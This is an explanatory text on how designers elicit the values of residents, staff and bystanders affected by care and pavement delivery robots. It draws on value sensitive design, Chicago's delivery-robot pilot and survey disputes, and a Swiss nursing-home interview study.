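# Learning what people want from robots in shared spaces: eliciting values, specifying behaviour and testing trust

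## What has to be found out, and why asking is hard

A socially embedded robot acts among people in a place with its own habits and relationships, such as a hospital ward, a private home or a pavement. Examples include delivery robots, hospital carts that carry linen and medicines, companion robots and robots that guide shoppers around a store. Many of the people around such a robot did not buy it and have no say in when it comes and goes. Value elicitation covers any procedure for finding out which values these people hold about a robot and what they mean by them. The findings are useful in practice only if developers can turn them into behaviour that a robot can carry out and a tester can check.

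Suppose a care home uses a robot to fetch residents for lunch. The robot knocks on a resident's closed door. May it then go in, or must it wait for her permission? Engineers can make either version safe by having the robot move slowly, stop before it touches anyone and keep clear of the bed. Either version can also get her to the dining room on time, though a robot that goes in without waiting would probably do so more often. Since safety and task success don't settle the question, the answer depends on what the room means to the resident, what staff and visitors usually do at her door, and how she would react if a robot did something else.

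*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) describes a similar gap in the lifting of patients. Lifting can be described as raising a patient from the bed at a certain angle, speed and force and setting them down safely in a wheelchair. A fuller description adds that the patient is vulnerable at that moment and learns whether to trust the carer, and that this relationship later affects how honestly the patient reports symptoms. A smaller example in the paper, which resembles waiting at a door, is a carer drawing the curtain before a bed bath. The curtain does not help with the washing, but it gives the patient privacy and dignity.

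Roboticists have not had much practice with such questions. Cheon and Su, in *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, analysed oral-history interviews with 27 pioneers of humanoid robotics. They found that the pioneers said remarkably little about values or ethics, and that the values they did mention were mostly engineering ones such as physical safety. The interviewers had asked mainly about careers and life stories, so the lack of discussion is weaker evidence than it first appears.

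### Values, norms, preferences and specifications

Here, a value is what a person or group considers important in life. Friedman, Kahn and Borning give friendship, morning tea and clean air as examples in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, but focus mainly on values that carry moral weight. The resident's privacy and autonomy are at stake at her door, and so is her safety, because she may have fallen and be unable to answer.

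A norm is a shared expectation that people do, or do not do, a kind of action in a given context. In one care home the staff knock and wait, while in another they knock as they walk in and nobody thinks it rude. Both homes may care about privacy, but a robot that copied the habits of the second would offend people in the first. A preference is even narrower, because it is what one person would choose for herself. A resident who finds it painful to get up may want the robot to come straight in, whatever the home's custom is.

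*Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) follows the psychologist Elliot Turiel in separating moral judgements, which people defend by appeal to fairness, rights or welfare, from judgements about convention and from matters that people regard as their own business. The same act can fall into different categories in different settings. Wearing a bathrobe is normally a personal choice, but at a dignitary's funeral it breaks a convention, and many people would also see it as disrespectful and therefore morally wrong. Entering a room unasked can also move between categories, depending on whether the resident is reading or undressing.

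Value sensitive design, the method set out in both works, also divides the people concerned into direct stakeholders, who use or operate the robot, and indirect stakeholders, who feel its effects without using it. The care worker who sends the robot and the resident who goes to lunch with it are direct stakeholders, while a visiting daughter is an indirect one. The same person can be both. A resident who shares a room is a direct stakeholder when the robot comes for her and an indirect one when it comes for her roommate.

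Designers easily overlook the indirect group, and a study from before the current wave of robots shows what they can miss. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues put a large screen in an office and showed a live view of the plaza outside, to test whether it benefited office workers. People crossing the plaza appeared on the screen without knowing it, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30 in depth. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, and this held whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions watched. Men in the plaza were also more likely to object than men who had sat in front of the screen. If the researchers had questioned only the office workers, they would have underestimated how much men mind being on camera. A pavement robot with cameras puts passers-by in much the same position as the people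 in the plaza.

The developer eventually needs a behaviour specification, which states what the robot must, may and must not do, precisely enough to build and test against. For the knocking robot, it might require the robot to wait outside after knocking until the resident says yes or opens the door, to alert a member of staff if 60 seconds pass without an answer, and never to open the door itself. The 60 seconds are only an example, but even this short specification favours some interests over others. It puts privacy first, leaves staff to deal with the risk of a fall, and overrides the wishes of any resident who would rather the robot came in.

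### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical study of the values that a technology affects. It grew out of a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer systems. The name first appeared in 1996. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three set up a laboratory for the approach.

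In the conceptual investigation, the team mostly reads and analyses. It works out whom the technology affects and which values are in play, and defines each value precisely enough to recognise or measure it later. In the empirical investigation, the team studies people, using any method from interviews to heart-rate measurement, and checks, among other things, whether they act as they say they do. In the technical investigation, the team examines the technology itself. For instance, some office video links show colleagues as a blur and others show them sharply, and that choice largely determines the balance between one worker's privacy and the group's wish to know who is in.

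Friedman and colleagues want each investigation to change the others, as happened in their work on web cookies, the small files that sites store on a visitor's computer. The team began by drawing five criteria for informed consent from research ethics: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then judged how well two leading browsers met those criteria over the five years from 1995. In 1999 a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user. The team built new cookie controls for the Mozilla browser, and trials of them showed that the five criteria were not enough. People who face constant requests can become numb to them and accept or refuse by rote, so their consent means little. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

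The same problem could easily arise in the care home. A robot that asks permission at the door several times a day may teach residents to say yes without thinking, and no definition of autonomy written beforehand would reveal that. Few projects repeat the cycle of investigations as the browser team did. Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel (2023), in *Towards a Wave Approach for Value Sensitive Design in Social Robotics*, complain that researchers seldom alternate between the investigations and have little guidance on how to do so.

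### A version for care robots

The method requires a team to look for values but does not specify which ones ought to count. The robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe developed care-centred value sensitive design to fill this gap, at first for robots in healthcare. She takes her values from care ethics, which starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities rather than from duties or consequences, as other theories do. The care ethicist Joan Tronto divides care into four stages and pairs each with a value. Each pair raises a different question at the resident's door.

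| Stage of care | Value | Question at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about: recognising a need | Attentiveness | Will anyone notice that she is unwell and would rather eat in her room? |
| Caring for: taking responsibility for the need | Responsibility | Who answers for what happens if she does not reply? |
| Care giving: doing the work | Competence | Does the robot bring her to lunch safely and at her pace? |
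| Care receiving: judging whether the care met the need | Reciprocity | Can she refuse, delay or correct the robot? |

A team that follows the method collects data on the care practice, analyses how these values appear in it, compares scenarios and makes recommendations. It can do this for an existing prototype or before anyone has built one. Van Wynsberghe gives particular attention to reciprocity. A robot may preserve, improve or damage the exchange between carer and patient or, with enough artificial intelligence, become a partner in it. She advises designers of new robots to aim to preserve or improve it. For example, a resident can ask for five more minutes when a care worker knocks and waits, but loses that exchange if a robot knocks and enters.

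Van Wynsberghe limits her method to activities that respond to someone's need and in which that person takes part intentionally. This excludes robots that wash windows or vacuum floors, and probably security patrols. She accepts that an infant or a person in a coma cannot take part in this sense, although both deserve care. This is awkward for care homes, because some residents with advanced dementia may be close to the same position. She also counts a pizza delivery robot among the candidates for her method, but a passer-by who steps aside for it on the pavement is not receiving care, and Tronto's four values are little help in deciding what the robot owes him.

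There is little evidence of how well the method works. *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, a study of robots in care, reports that no known empirical project had followed the method, although many researchers cite it. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, an engineering thesis from Delft, Landuyt (2026) describes it as a theoretical model without the practical tools that designers need.

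### Fixed values or discovered ones

Van Wynsberghe chooses values in advance, which is one position in a longer dispute over where a project should begin. Friedman and Hendry recount that critics have attacked value sensitive design from opposite sides. Some moral philosophers, including Manders-Huits and van de Poel, find its account of values underspecified, because if a value is whatever people consider important, the method cannot separate a moral claim from a preference. Researchers such as Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche, who work with particular cultures and communities, suspect that it treats too much as universal.

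Much of the argument is about lists of values. Friedman and her colleagues published a table of 13 values that often matter in system design, from privacy and autonomy to courtesy and calmness, which they meant to prompt thought. Friedman and Hendry concede that any such list favours the values on it and the groups who recognise themselves in it. They defend lists because without one each project has to define its values from scratch, and because a list helps to give human values a place in the design process at all. Newer lists exist for robots, including one that Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) compiled from research on healthcare, education and private homes. Two focus groups of technology ethics experts validated it. The list saves a team time, but it may miss things that matter to the residents of a particular home, despite the experts' approval. Even the care-centred framework has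 needed additions. Other researchers have extended it to touch, and *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* proposes extending it to the emotional work that carers do.

Dignum, Dignum and colleagues point out in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* that a group can accept the result of a participatory process without that result being morally acceptable. If the staff and most of the families agree that the robot may walk in, their agreement does not settle whether it wrongs the resident who objects.

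Some projects have combined the two starting points. The developers of UrbanSim, a program that simulates how cities grow, committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, and let planners, businesses and citizens bring their own other values. The psychological claim behind value sensitive design also supports combining them. Friedman and colleagues argue that certain values are universal when stated abstractly but vary at the level of particular acts. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, keep some forms of privacy through conventions of behaviour, whereas most Western households rely on separate rooms. If this is right, a good part of the dispute is about the level of description. A team can fix privacy as a value beforehand and still have to ask what it requires at a particular door. The two sides still disagree about the harder cases, in which the people concerned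 reject the value itself or rank it far lower than an ethicist would.

### Why asking is hard

Most people who answer questions about robots have never lived with one, so they judge the robot they imagine. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* reports that caregivers expected robots to add to their burden, because they pictured older people needing supervision to use them. The older people paid little attention to ease of use. Some thought a robot could not attend to detail, while others thought it might do better than a rude or inattentive carer. These older people all valued attentiveness but made different guesses about whether a robot could provide it. Such answers are evidence of what people value, but poor evidence of how they will live with an actual robot.

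Friedman and colleagues warn that people cannot reflect directly on many of the concepts they hold, and recommend asking about a hypothetical situation, an everyday event or something the person has just done, rather than asking directly about values. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* questions whether values are inner preferences that an interviewer can collect at all. It treats what designers say about their values in interviews as something they do in the conversation that deserves analysis in its own right.

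Two groups can also endorse the same value in a survey and want different robots, because they understand the word differently. A developer who hears "security" may think of locks and alarms. In *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia*, a review of research in nursing homes, residents' security included the feeling that care professionals heard them, knew where they were and would respond. That finding is partly second-hand, since 17 of the 20 articles that described residents relied at least in part on other people's accounts of them. "Trust" is also ambiguous, as some researchers mean a relationship between people and others mean a system that performs as expected.

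Even a clear and sincere wish needs more detail before a robot can follow it. Dignum and colleagues note that descriptions of values are usually too abstract for a system specification. A robot told to "respect my privacy" still needs rules for how long to wait, whether a grunt counts as a yes, and what to do when the resident is deaf, asleep or on the floor. Often the programmer has to fill those gaps. Dignum and colleagues describe how a robot's priorities may be set by the order in which its possible plans appear in a file.

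A careful team first decides whom to ask. It then holds interviews and workshops, presents people with scenarios and observes how they behave around robots already in use. Where values or groups conflict, the team has to decide between them and record why. It then writes the outcome as rules, for example in the SLEEC format (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms), and as settings for movement. Finally, it runs tests with the people concerned, including tests of whether they trust the robot as much as is warranted. Any of these tests may send the team back to an earlier step, and Schmiedel and colleagues distinguish three reasons: the team chose the wrong values, turned the right values into the wrong requirements, or implemented sound requirements badly. In the example of the resident's door, the team must return to its study of values if the resident cares more about quick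 help after a fall than about privacy. It must change the requirement if 60 seconds is too short for someone with a walking frame, and fix the implementation if the microphone misses her "no".

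## Choosing whom to ask

Stakeholder analysis means listing the people a robot affects, sorting them by the part they play, and deciding whom to consult and who can say no. Starting with the robot's tasks helps, because a team that starts with whoever is paying for the robot can easily miss the other people it affects.

If the team follows a meal-delivery robot along the pavement for a whole day, including the hours when it waits, charges or sits stuck at a kerb, it will list more people than the restaurant's staff and the customer. For each task, the team writes down who handles the robot, who has to move or wait because of it, and whom its cameras record. It then sorts these people into users, the workers and operators who keep the robot going, and bystanders.

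| Task | Users | Workers and operators | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an order | Restaurant owner | Operator who brings the robot to its spot | People who have to walk around it |
| Loading the meal | Restaurant owner | Kitchen staff | Delivery riders at the same counter |
| Travelling and crossing roads | Customer tracking the order | Remote operator | Walkers, wheelchair users, street cleaners, drivers |
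| Handing over the meal | Customer | Remote operator | Neighbours, building managers |
| Getting stuck | Customer whose meal is late | Whoever comes to free it | People whose way it blocks, or who stop to help |

Kitchen staff who load the robot are direct stakeholders, even if their employer joined the scheme without asking them. A customer becomes an indirect stakeholder whenever she meets a robot on the pavement delivering someone else's meal.

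The team's choice from this list depends on what it wants to learn. To find out how common an opinion is, it needs a sample that resembles the whole population, ideally a random one. To find out what could go wrong, it should look for the people with the most to lose, however few they are. If one resident in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 500 will include about five wheelchair users, too few to show the range of problems they meet, some of them serious. According to *Delivery Robots*, a policy page from Living Streets, a British walking charity that opposes the machines, a robot at the University of Pittsburgh blocked a student from reaching the only dropped kerb on a pavement. A team therefore has to recruit people with mobility disabilities deliberately, whether for interviews or to help design the robot.

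Bystanders are difficult to recruit because nobody has a list of them. *Robots Among Us* describes how students in San José stopped 82 pedestrians who had shared a pavement with delivery robots and used the city's survey questions to ask about first reactions, safety, and interest in receiving a delivery by robot. This method reaches people who would never fill in a company's feedback form, but it misses anyone who has stopped using that street. That gap may matter because Living Streets' *My pavements are not for sale* reports that some people expect the robots to discourage them from leaving home. A street survey also misses housebound people, who may have the most to gain from deliveries. The students also interviewed community members and organisations, which is one way to hear from both groups.

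Before the first interview, the team also needs to work out what each group can refuse. A customer may be able to decline a robot for her own order, a restaurant can leave the scheme, and a city can withdraw a permit. A pedestrian can usually do none of these things. If the team consults her, it should tell her who will make the decision and whether her answer could change it.

### The people who keep the robot running

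Companies present their robots as autonomous, so it is easy to leave the workers' column half empty. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) did more than 120 hours of fieldwork over two weeks in two districts of Seoul where delivery robots had been running for at least 18 months. They walked beside the robots and interviewed field operators, as well as owners and staff at 15 businesses. They also held more than 30 short interviews with "involuntary contributors", people who regularly shared space with the robots but had not signed up to help them. These included motorcycle riders, street cleaners, parcel couriers, building managers and people handing out leaflets.

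Field operators followed the robots in casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd. They drove the robots to their standby points by hand each morning, adjusted their speed and route, and dealt with breakdowns. When a customer came out to collect a meal, the operator hid in a nearby building and emerged only if the customer had trouble. A customer who praised such a robot for managing on its own would have been judging the robot and the hidden operator together, so a team that relied on that praise would overestimate what the robot could do alone.

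Shop staff took on work that riders used to do. They carried orders outside, loaded them, and watched a separate app that did not connect to the till. They had to split orders that were too big for one robot. If they were slow to respond, the platform sent repeated alerts or placed an automated call. One worker described being alone at the counter and unable to keep up. Some owners, though, were glad to have less friction with riders, others valued the publicity, and some stopped accepting robot orders at busy times.

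People on the street gave answers a team might not have guessed. Delivery riders told Cheon and Shin that they did not see the robots as competitors, though an analyst would probably list them as workers afraid for their jobs. The riders said the robots were slow and could not work in the rain. A cargo driver, however, had learned to move his cart aside at lunchtime, when two robots came through together, and pedestrians also made way. The robots honked at or spoke to people in their path but went silently around dogs and boxes. Cheon and Shin call the resulting expectation that people will yield "robot privilege".

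Both districts were government-supported test areas, and companies may use fewer attendants once a service becomes routine. But the point still applies elsewhere. In Chicago, human "pilots" can guide Coco's robots using the robots' cameras.

### Pavement robots in Chicago

Chicago's city council approved a pilot for delivery robots in September 2022. The mayor's announcement, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (City of Chicago, 2022), describes two-year permits for robots on pavements and crossings within set zones. The transport department was to assess whether the robots could operate safely "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". A working group of city agencies and unnamed "community partners" had already concluded that a small pilot would keep Chicago competitive with other large cities.

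Coco Robotics received its licence in November 2024 and started the next month in the West Loop and Fulton Market, just west of the city centre. Serve Robotics followed in September 2025 with a delivery area covering 14 neighbourhoods. That autumn a resident, Josh Robertson, began a petition to pause the pilot. He told CBS News (*Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*) that he had been pleased at first to see the robots, but changed his mind after one came towards his family with its headlights on and they instinctively got out of its way. He wanted the city to publish its findings on safety and disability access, hold a public hearing and set clear rules.

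The petition had more than 2,350 signatures by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*, and its website had collected over 350 incident reports. The most common complaint was that robots stopped in the way on pavements or crossings. Some people reported collisions. One man, Anthony Jonas, stumbled over a robot near his home, hit his eyelid on its flag and needed stitches.

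By contrast, Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents to the city in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. The accounts probably differ partly because each side was counting different things. The permit requires companies to report injuries, whereas anyone could report a blocked pavement on the petition's form without proof. Complaints also varied by area. The alderman (ward councillor) for the 34th Ward, where Coco had started, told Axios that he had received only a handful of questions.

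When the companies wanted to expand in the 1st Ward, its alderman, Daniel La Spata, held an online meeting with residents on 2 February 2026 and then circulated an online survey. The survey drew roughly 500 responses, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*. In *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*, La Spata (2026) announced that 83.7% of respondents from the ward strongly disagreed with further expansion and that neither company would expand there. He did not ask Coco to leave the small area where it already operated, so its robots stayed there regardless of how residents of that area had answered.

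In one week in March, a robot from each company smashed a bus shelter, though neither crash was in the 1st Ward. La Spata asked what the city gained from the robots. Mayor Brandon Johnson told critics that the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what worked and what needed improvement.

On 9 October 2026 two customers filed proposed class-action lawsuits, one against Coco and one against Serve. They allege that as customers collected their food, the robots scanned their faces and hands without the written notice and consent that Illinois law requires for biometric data. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers' hands and face* that the complaints also allege that the robots scan people they meet on the pavement. Both companies deny the allegations. Coco says it has collected no biometric data in Chicago, and Serve says it does not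 use its sensor data to identify anyone.

In June, as it prepared to expand on the South Side, Serve joined the 6th Ward's alderman, Will Hall, in offering free restaurant meals to people who came to meet the robots. Nearly 100 did, according to Serve Robotics' *“Free Lunch on the Robots” Comes to Chicago’s 6th Ward*. The event let people question the company and see a robot move, which an online survey cannot do, but a free lunch is a poor way to find out who objects. In December the company extended its service to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

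Customers could opt out of robot delivery in the apps they used to order food, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026). People walking down the street had no such choice about meeting a robot. The privacy dispute has the same imbalance, because a company can ask customers for written consent in an app but has no practical way to ask everyone its robots pass.

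### What 500 replies can show

La Spata's survey is an example of self-selection, in which people decide for themselves whether to be in a sample. People who were angry about the robots had more reason to reply than residents who hardly noticed them.

The possible error is easy to calculate. Chicago has 50 wards and had about 2.75 million residents at the 2020 census, so an average ward has about 55,000. If the 1st Ward is about that size, 500 replies came from less than 1% of its residents. Around 418 of them (83.7%) were strongly against expansion. Nothing is known about the other 54,500 residents, so the true number of strong opponents could lie anywhere between two extremes:

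- If no one else was strongly opposed, the share is 418 ÷ 55,000, or about 0.8%.
- If everyone else was strongly opposed, it is (418 + 54,500) ÷ 55,000, or about 99.9%.

Leaving out children would barely change either figure. If the 500 had been a random sample in which everyone replied, the usual 95% margin of error would have been about three percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 80% to 87%. Both calculations use the same number of replies, so the much narrower range comes entirely from assuming that people who replied resemble people who did not.

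Neither extreme is likely, but less extreme self-selection could still make the survey misleading. Suppose 1.5% of strong opponents replied but only 0.3% of everyone else. A ward split almost evenly between the two groups would then produce about 418 replies from strong opponents and 81 from others, which matches the survey. If strong opponents were ten times as likely to reply, rather than five, they would be only about a third of the ward. With so few people replying at all, a fivefold difference is quite plausible.

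A team could narrow the range by drawing addresses at random, offering paper and telephone versions, and following up with people who do not answer at first. It could also weight the replies so that age groups, for example, count in proportion to their numbers in the ward. But weighting by age does not help if annoyed 40-year-olds are more likely to reply than contented ones.

La Spata's decision may still have been reasonable. More than 400 people told him they were strongly opposed, and an elected official can justifiably act on a minority's intense objections, particularly if they concern access to the pavement. The survey is weaker evidence of what the whole ward thinks. It is an even weaker guide to design, because someone who opposes expansion may want slower robots, fewer cameras or no robots at all, and each of these would lead to a different specification.

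### British polls and the operators' case

Opinion polls reduce this problem. YouGov, the polling company, chooses respondents from a large panel and weights the results to match the population, so a campaign cannot fill the poll with its supporters. But people still volunteer for the panel, and most respondents in a national poll about delivery robots have probably never shared a pavement with one.

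Living Streets has used YouGov polling in its campaign to ban pavement robots in Britain. According to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026), which gives no sample size or dates, the group said 60% of people think the robots should not be on pavements. Living Streets' own campaign page puts the figure at "half of Britons". Both sources report that four in five people expect problems for blind or disabled pedestrians. The two headline figures may come from different polls, or from different ways of treating undecided people. If a sixth of respondents had no opinion, for instance, 50% of all respondents would be 60% of those who took a side. Both figures are well below the 83.7% opposition in Chicago's 1st Ward, but the British figure concerns whether robots should be on pavements at all, while La Spata asked whether an existing service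 should grow.

Other surveys have found people more favourable. In *The Debate* (Moloney, 2026), Rory Daniels of the trade association TechUK cites a Cambridgeshire County Council survey in which 93% of residents liked or loved their local robots. He does not explain how the council found its respondents, so the figure deserves the same caution as La Spata's. *National Delivery Driver Week* (2025), by the radio station Alice 96.5, summarises a YouGov poll in the United States in which 40% of people considered delivery robots a good thing and 35% were opposed. Approving of a technology in general is evidently not the same as wanting to use it, since only 5% would rather have a robot than a person bring their food, while 34% did not mind.

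The operators' main argument is that robots replace cars. Serve's spokesperson told Axios that two-ton cars handle about 90% of local deliveries, and that fewer of them would mean safer streets, less congestion and lower emissions. Daniels adds that the robots bring shopping and medicine to housebound people and lower costs for independent restaurants. Living Streets counters in *Our pavements are not for sale* that bicycles and e-bikes can already deliver without carbon emissions. How much the robots help therefore depends on what they replace in a given city, which its transport department can measure. The views of housebound customers are harder to collect, and a survey about pavements is likely to miss them.

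Miki Kuusi, chief executive of the delivery company Deliveroo, argues that people raise fears in theory and then find that the robots blend into the city. He could be right about many people who have only imagined the robots, but Robertson had the opposite experience in Chicago. A researcher could test Kuusi's claim by questioning the same residents before the robots arrive and again some months later, and tracking who drops out or begins to avoid the area.

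### Whether people can refuse

Choosing the right people to ask achieves little if they can only choose between different kinds of robot. Thill (2026) argues in *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* that research on human-robot interaction makes this mistake. He points to major conferences in the field whose themes concern how to make society accept robots, not whether society wants them. When researchers do involve stakeholders, he argues, they typically ask how to introduce the robot or which version people would prefer. In the care home, this would mean asking a resident whether the robot should wait 30 or 60 seconds at her door, but never whether she wants a robot to fetch her. The team could then report that residents prefer 60 seconds, and a reader might conclude that the residents had agreed to the robot.

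One reply is that people already encounter robots in places such as Chicago's West Loop, and finding out how a robot should pass a wheelchair is useful even if the city eventually removes it. Thill proposes that researchers ask whether a study would still contribute anything if a society full of social robots never came about, and he accepts that studies of existing machines, including delivery robots, can pass that test.

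This reply is less persuasive when a company puts its robots on the street before anyone has consulted the people there. Living Streets' *Pavement Overload* complains that those most at risk in Britain, such as blind people and wheelchair users, "had no say whatsoever". The government says that existing schemes run in partnership with local authorities, and that it will consult the public in detail before any permanent regulations take effect. But in *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*, Hendy, writing as a minister, acknowledged that no court had tested whether the deployments were legal. If people could not refuse robots that were already present, a company could avoid the question of refusal by deploying them first.

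A better reply is to make refusal a real option in the study. Researchers can begin with the problem, such as slow deliveries or too many cars, and let people propose solutions before anyone mentions a robot. They can include "no robot" as an answer to every design question. They should also establish who has the authority to act on that answer and what result would lead that person to do so. Chicago's pilot usefully ends after May 2027 unless the council acts, so supporters of the robots have to win a vote to keep them. But the city's 2022 announcement gave no level of injury or obstruction at which the pilot would stop early.

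Refusal can also deprive people of a service they want. When La Spata kept the robots out of most of the 1st Ward, he decided for the residents who would have ordered from them as well as for those who objected. When a robot serves one person at a time, a team can often avoid this by letting each person choose. A resident who does not want the care-home robot at her door can tell the staff, and her neighbour can still have it. But the robot has to use the corridor to reach the neighbour, so if one resident could keep it out of the corridor, everyone else would lose the service.

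## Interviews and workshops

Once a team has decided whom to ask, it needs questions that a resident, a nurse or a passer-by can answer. In a value-oriented interview, the interviewer asks about particular situations and looks for the values behind the answers. These interviews are usually semi-structured, meaning the interviewer brings a fixed set of topics but follows up on whatever the person raises. In a workshop, several people discuss the robot together and often make something, such as a sketch or a story.

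In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) used interviews and group discussions in a Swiss nursing home. They were planning a robot that would find residents, remind them of a therapy appointment and walk with them to the therapy room. Residents would arrive on time and staff would have less to do.

### A robot that walks residents to therapy

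The study involved 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The interviews took place in the home and lasted 30 to 45 minutes. In the first phase, the interviewer asked what mattered to the participant in each of the robot's six tasks, both as staff do them now and as a robot might do them. In the second phase, the participant received 14 cards, each naming and briefly defining a value, then chose the three most important values for each task and explained why.

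The values on the cards were autonomy, calmness, empathy, competence, courtesy, curiosity, fairness, helpfulness, privacy, respect, responsibility, safety, trust and wellbeing. Zhong and Schmiedel took them from van Wynsberghe's care framework, value sensitive design, an international charter for healthcare and a set of principles for AI. They merged overlapping values, such as equality and freedom from bias, and left out those that seemed irrelevant, such as environmental sustainability.

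Asking open questions before showing the cards let the researchers see what people raised without help. If the cards had come first, people would probably have answered in the cards' words. The cards could then prompt people to mention things they had not thought of. The list still had some influence on the results, because the researchers later used it to label the open answers.

Going task by task produces more specific answers than asking about the robot as a whole. Asked in general, a therapist might say that the robot should be safe. Asked about the walk to therapy, one therapist wanted residents to be able to lean on the robot, because they sometimes stop and say they feel dizzy. That would require a sturdier machine than one that only talks and leads the way. Each of the six tasks brought out different requests:

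| Task | A request | Value it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the assignment | Read the appointments calendar automatically | Efficiency |
| Finding the resident | Overtake people in the corridor on their left, with a signal | Safety |
| Reminding the resident | Encourage her to go, but let her decide | Care and autonomy |
| Guiding her | Match her walking speed | Safety and individuality |
| Keeping in contact on the way | Notice whether she feels like talking | Calmness |
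| Handing her over | Pass on news of her condition between nurses and therapists | Collaboration |

The drawback is the time it takes. Six tasks in two phases require 12 rounds of questions, so a 30- to 45-minute interview allows 2.5 to 3.75 minutes for each round. A frail resident may need most of that time to understand the task.

The cards made people choose, and gave those who struggled to name a value something to point at. They also revealed differences in what people meant by a value. The trust card defined trust as a firm belief that a person or thing is reliable. One resident pointed to it and said he was convinced that whatever he told the robot would stay confidential, which is different from trusting it to find the right room.

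Zhong and Schmiedel argue that their list is valid because people selected every card more than once. This is weak support because chance could produce the same result. Someone who completes all six tasks makes 18 choices from 14 cards, so ten people choosing at random would, between them, pick each card about 13 times on average. The reasons people gave are much better evidence that a value matters to them.

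The researchers also held two 90-minute focus groups. In one, five care staff, three therapists and a bystander discussed the benefits and problems they expected. In the other, three residents, accompanied by a member of staff, watched a real robot demonstrate different ways of interacting with them. Seeing a real robot lets residents react to something other than the machines they have seen in films, and makes it easier for them to comment on its speed, voice or approach. However, they may then be judging that particular model rather than robots in general. Any difference between the two groups could also arise partly because one watched a demonstration and the other discussed expectations.

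### From a remark to a value

Interviews and group discussions produce many pages of transcript. In qualitative coding, a researcher attaches a short label, or code, to each relevant passage, merges labels that mean nearly the same thing and groups those that remain into themes. Zhong and Schmiedel reduced 315 codes to 104.

The therapist's remark about dizziness shows how coding can remove details that engineers need. The researchers merged two of the initial codes, "Getting to the therapy room without accidents" and "Ensuring safety by providing guidance to the destination", into "Protecting resident from danger on the way to the therapy room", under the theme "Robot in Motion". The remark fits that code and the value of safety, but an engineer who received only the code would not know that the robot has to bear a person's weight. A team should therefore keep the original words attached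 to the code.

The coders sometimes added a value that no interviewee had picked. For example, some interviewees wanted the robot to refer to a resident's life story in small talk, and linked this to the curiosity card. The coders kept curiosity and added individuality, because the interviewees also seemed to want the robot to recognise each resident as a particular person. Individuality became the second most mentioned value in the study. There was no individuality card, so this ranking depends on the coders' interpretation.

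In a third example, one resident said that the robot should knock on the door, come in and explain why it was there, so that the resident could see who it was. Another said it should not enter without permission. Zhong and Schmiedel discuss both remarks under physical privacy and interpret the second as a wish to control one's personal space. A developer who read only the word "privacy" in a summary would not learn that the two residents wanted opposite things from the robot.

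To check the results, a second member of the team independently assigned values from the list to the 315 initial codes and suggested additional values. The two coders settled their disagreements by discussion. Zhong and Schmiedel do not report how often the coders agreed before the discussion, which would have shown how much the values depended on who did the coding.

A high rate of agreement can mislead, because two coders will sometimes agree by chance. If each coder marks 20 out of 100 remarks as being about safety, and they choose the remarks at random, they will agree on 68 on average, made up of four that both marked and 64 that neither did. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible. If the coders agree on 84 remarks, kappa is (84 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.5, which is usually considered only moderate.

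The final list had 22 values. Fourteen came from the cards, all of which had been selected, and eight were new. Six of the new values (care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment, individuality and perceived control) came from the coding, a bystander added humour, and a caregiver added mindfulness. Zhong and Schmiedel then grouped most of the 22 under safety, autonomy, privacy, care and trust. They left humour, mindfulness and enjoyment out of the detailed discussion because people had said little about them.

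### Where the groups disagreed

A value tension arises when serving one value, or one group's values, harms another. In one example, a resident refused to go to therapy. Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to encourage her before it accepted her answer, but the residents did not ask for this. Therapists said they try at least twice, and one doubted that a robot could recognise when another sentence or two might help. Every group still agreed that the final decision was the resident's.

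Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot explain the benefits of therapy, accept a refusal and tell the staff, who can then step in. This respects the resident's decision only if the staff also respect it. If a nurse arrives every time someone refuses, residents may learn that saying no to the robot achieves nothing. The groups also understood respect differently. Residents associated it with accepting their decisions, while two of the three relatives thought the robot needed some authority because residents might not follow it otherwise.

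The walk back caused a sharper conflict. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, but caregivers worried that those who could not judge the danger might fall or get lost, and that staff would have to search for them. One caregiver said that safety came first. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot negotiate, give way to the resident and notify staff. They also ask how much freedom to allow someone whose judgement is impaired, but their proposal does not answer that question.

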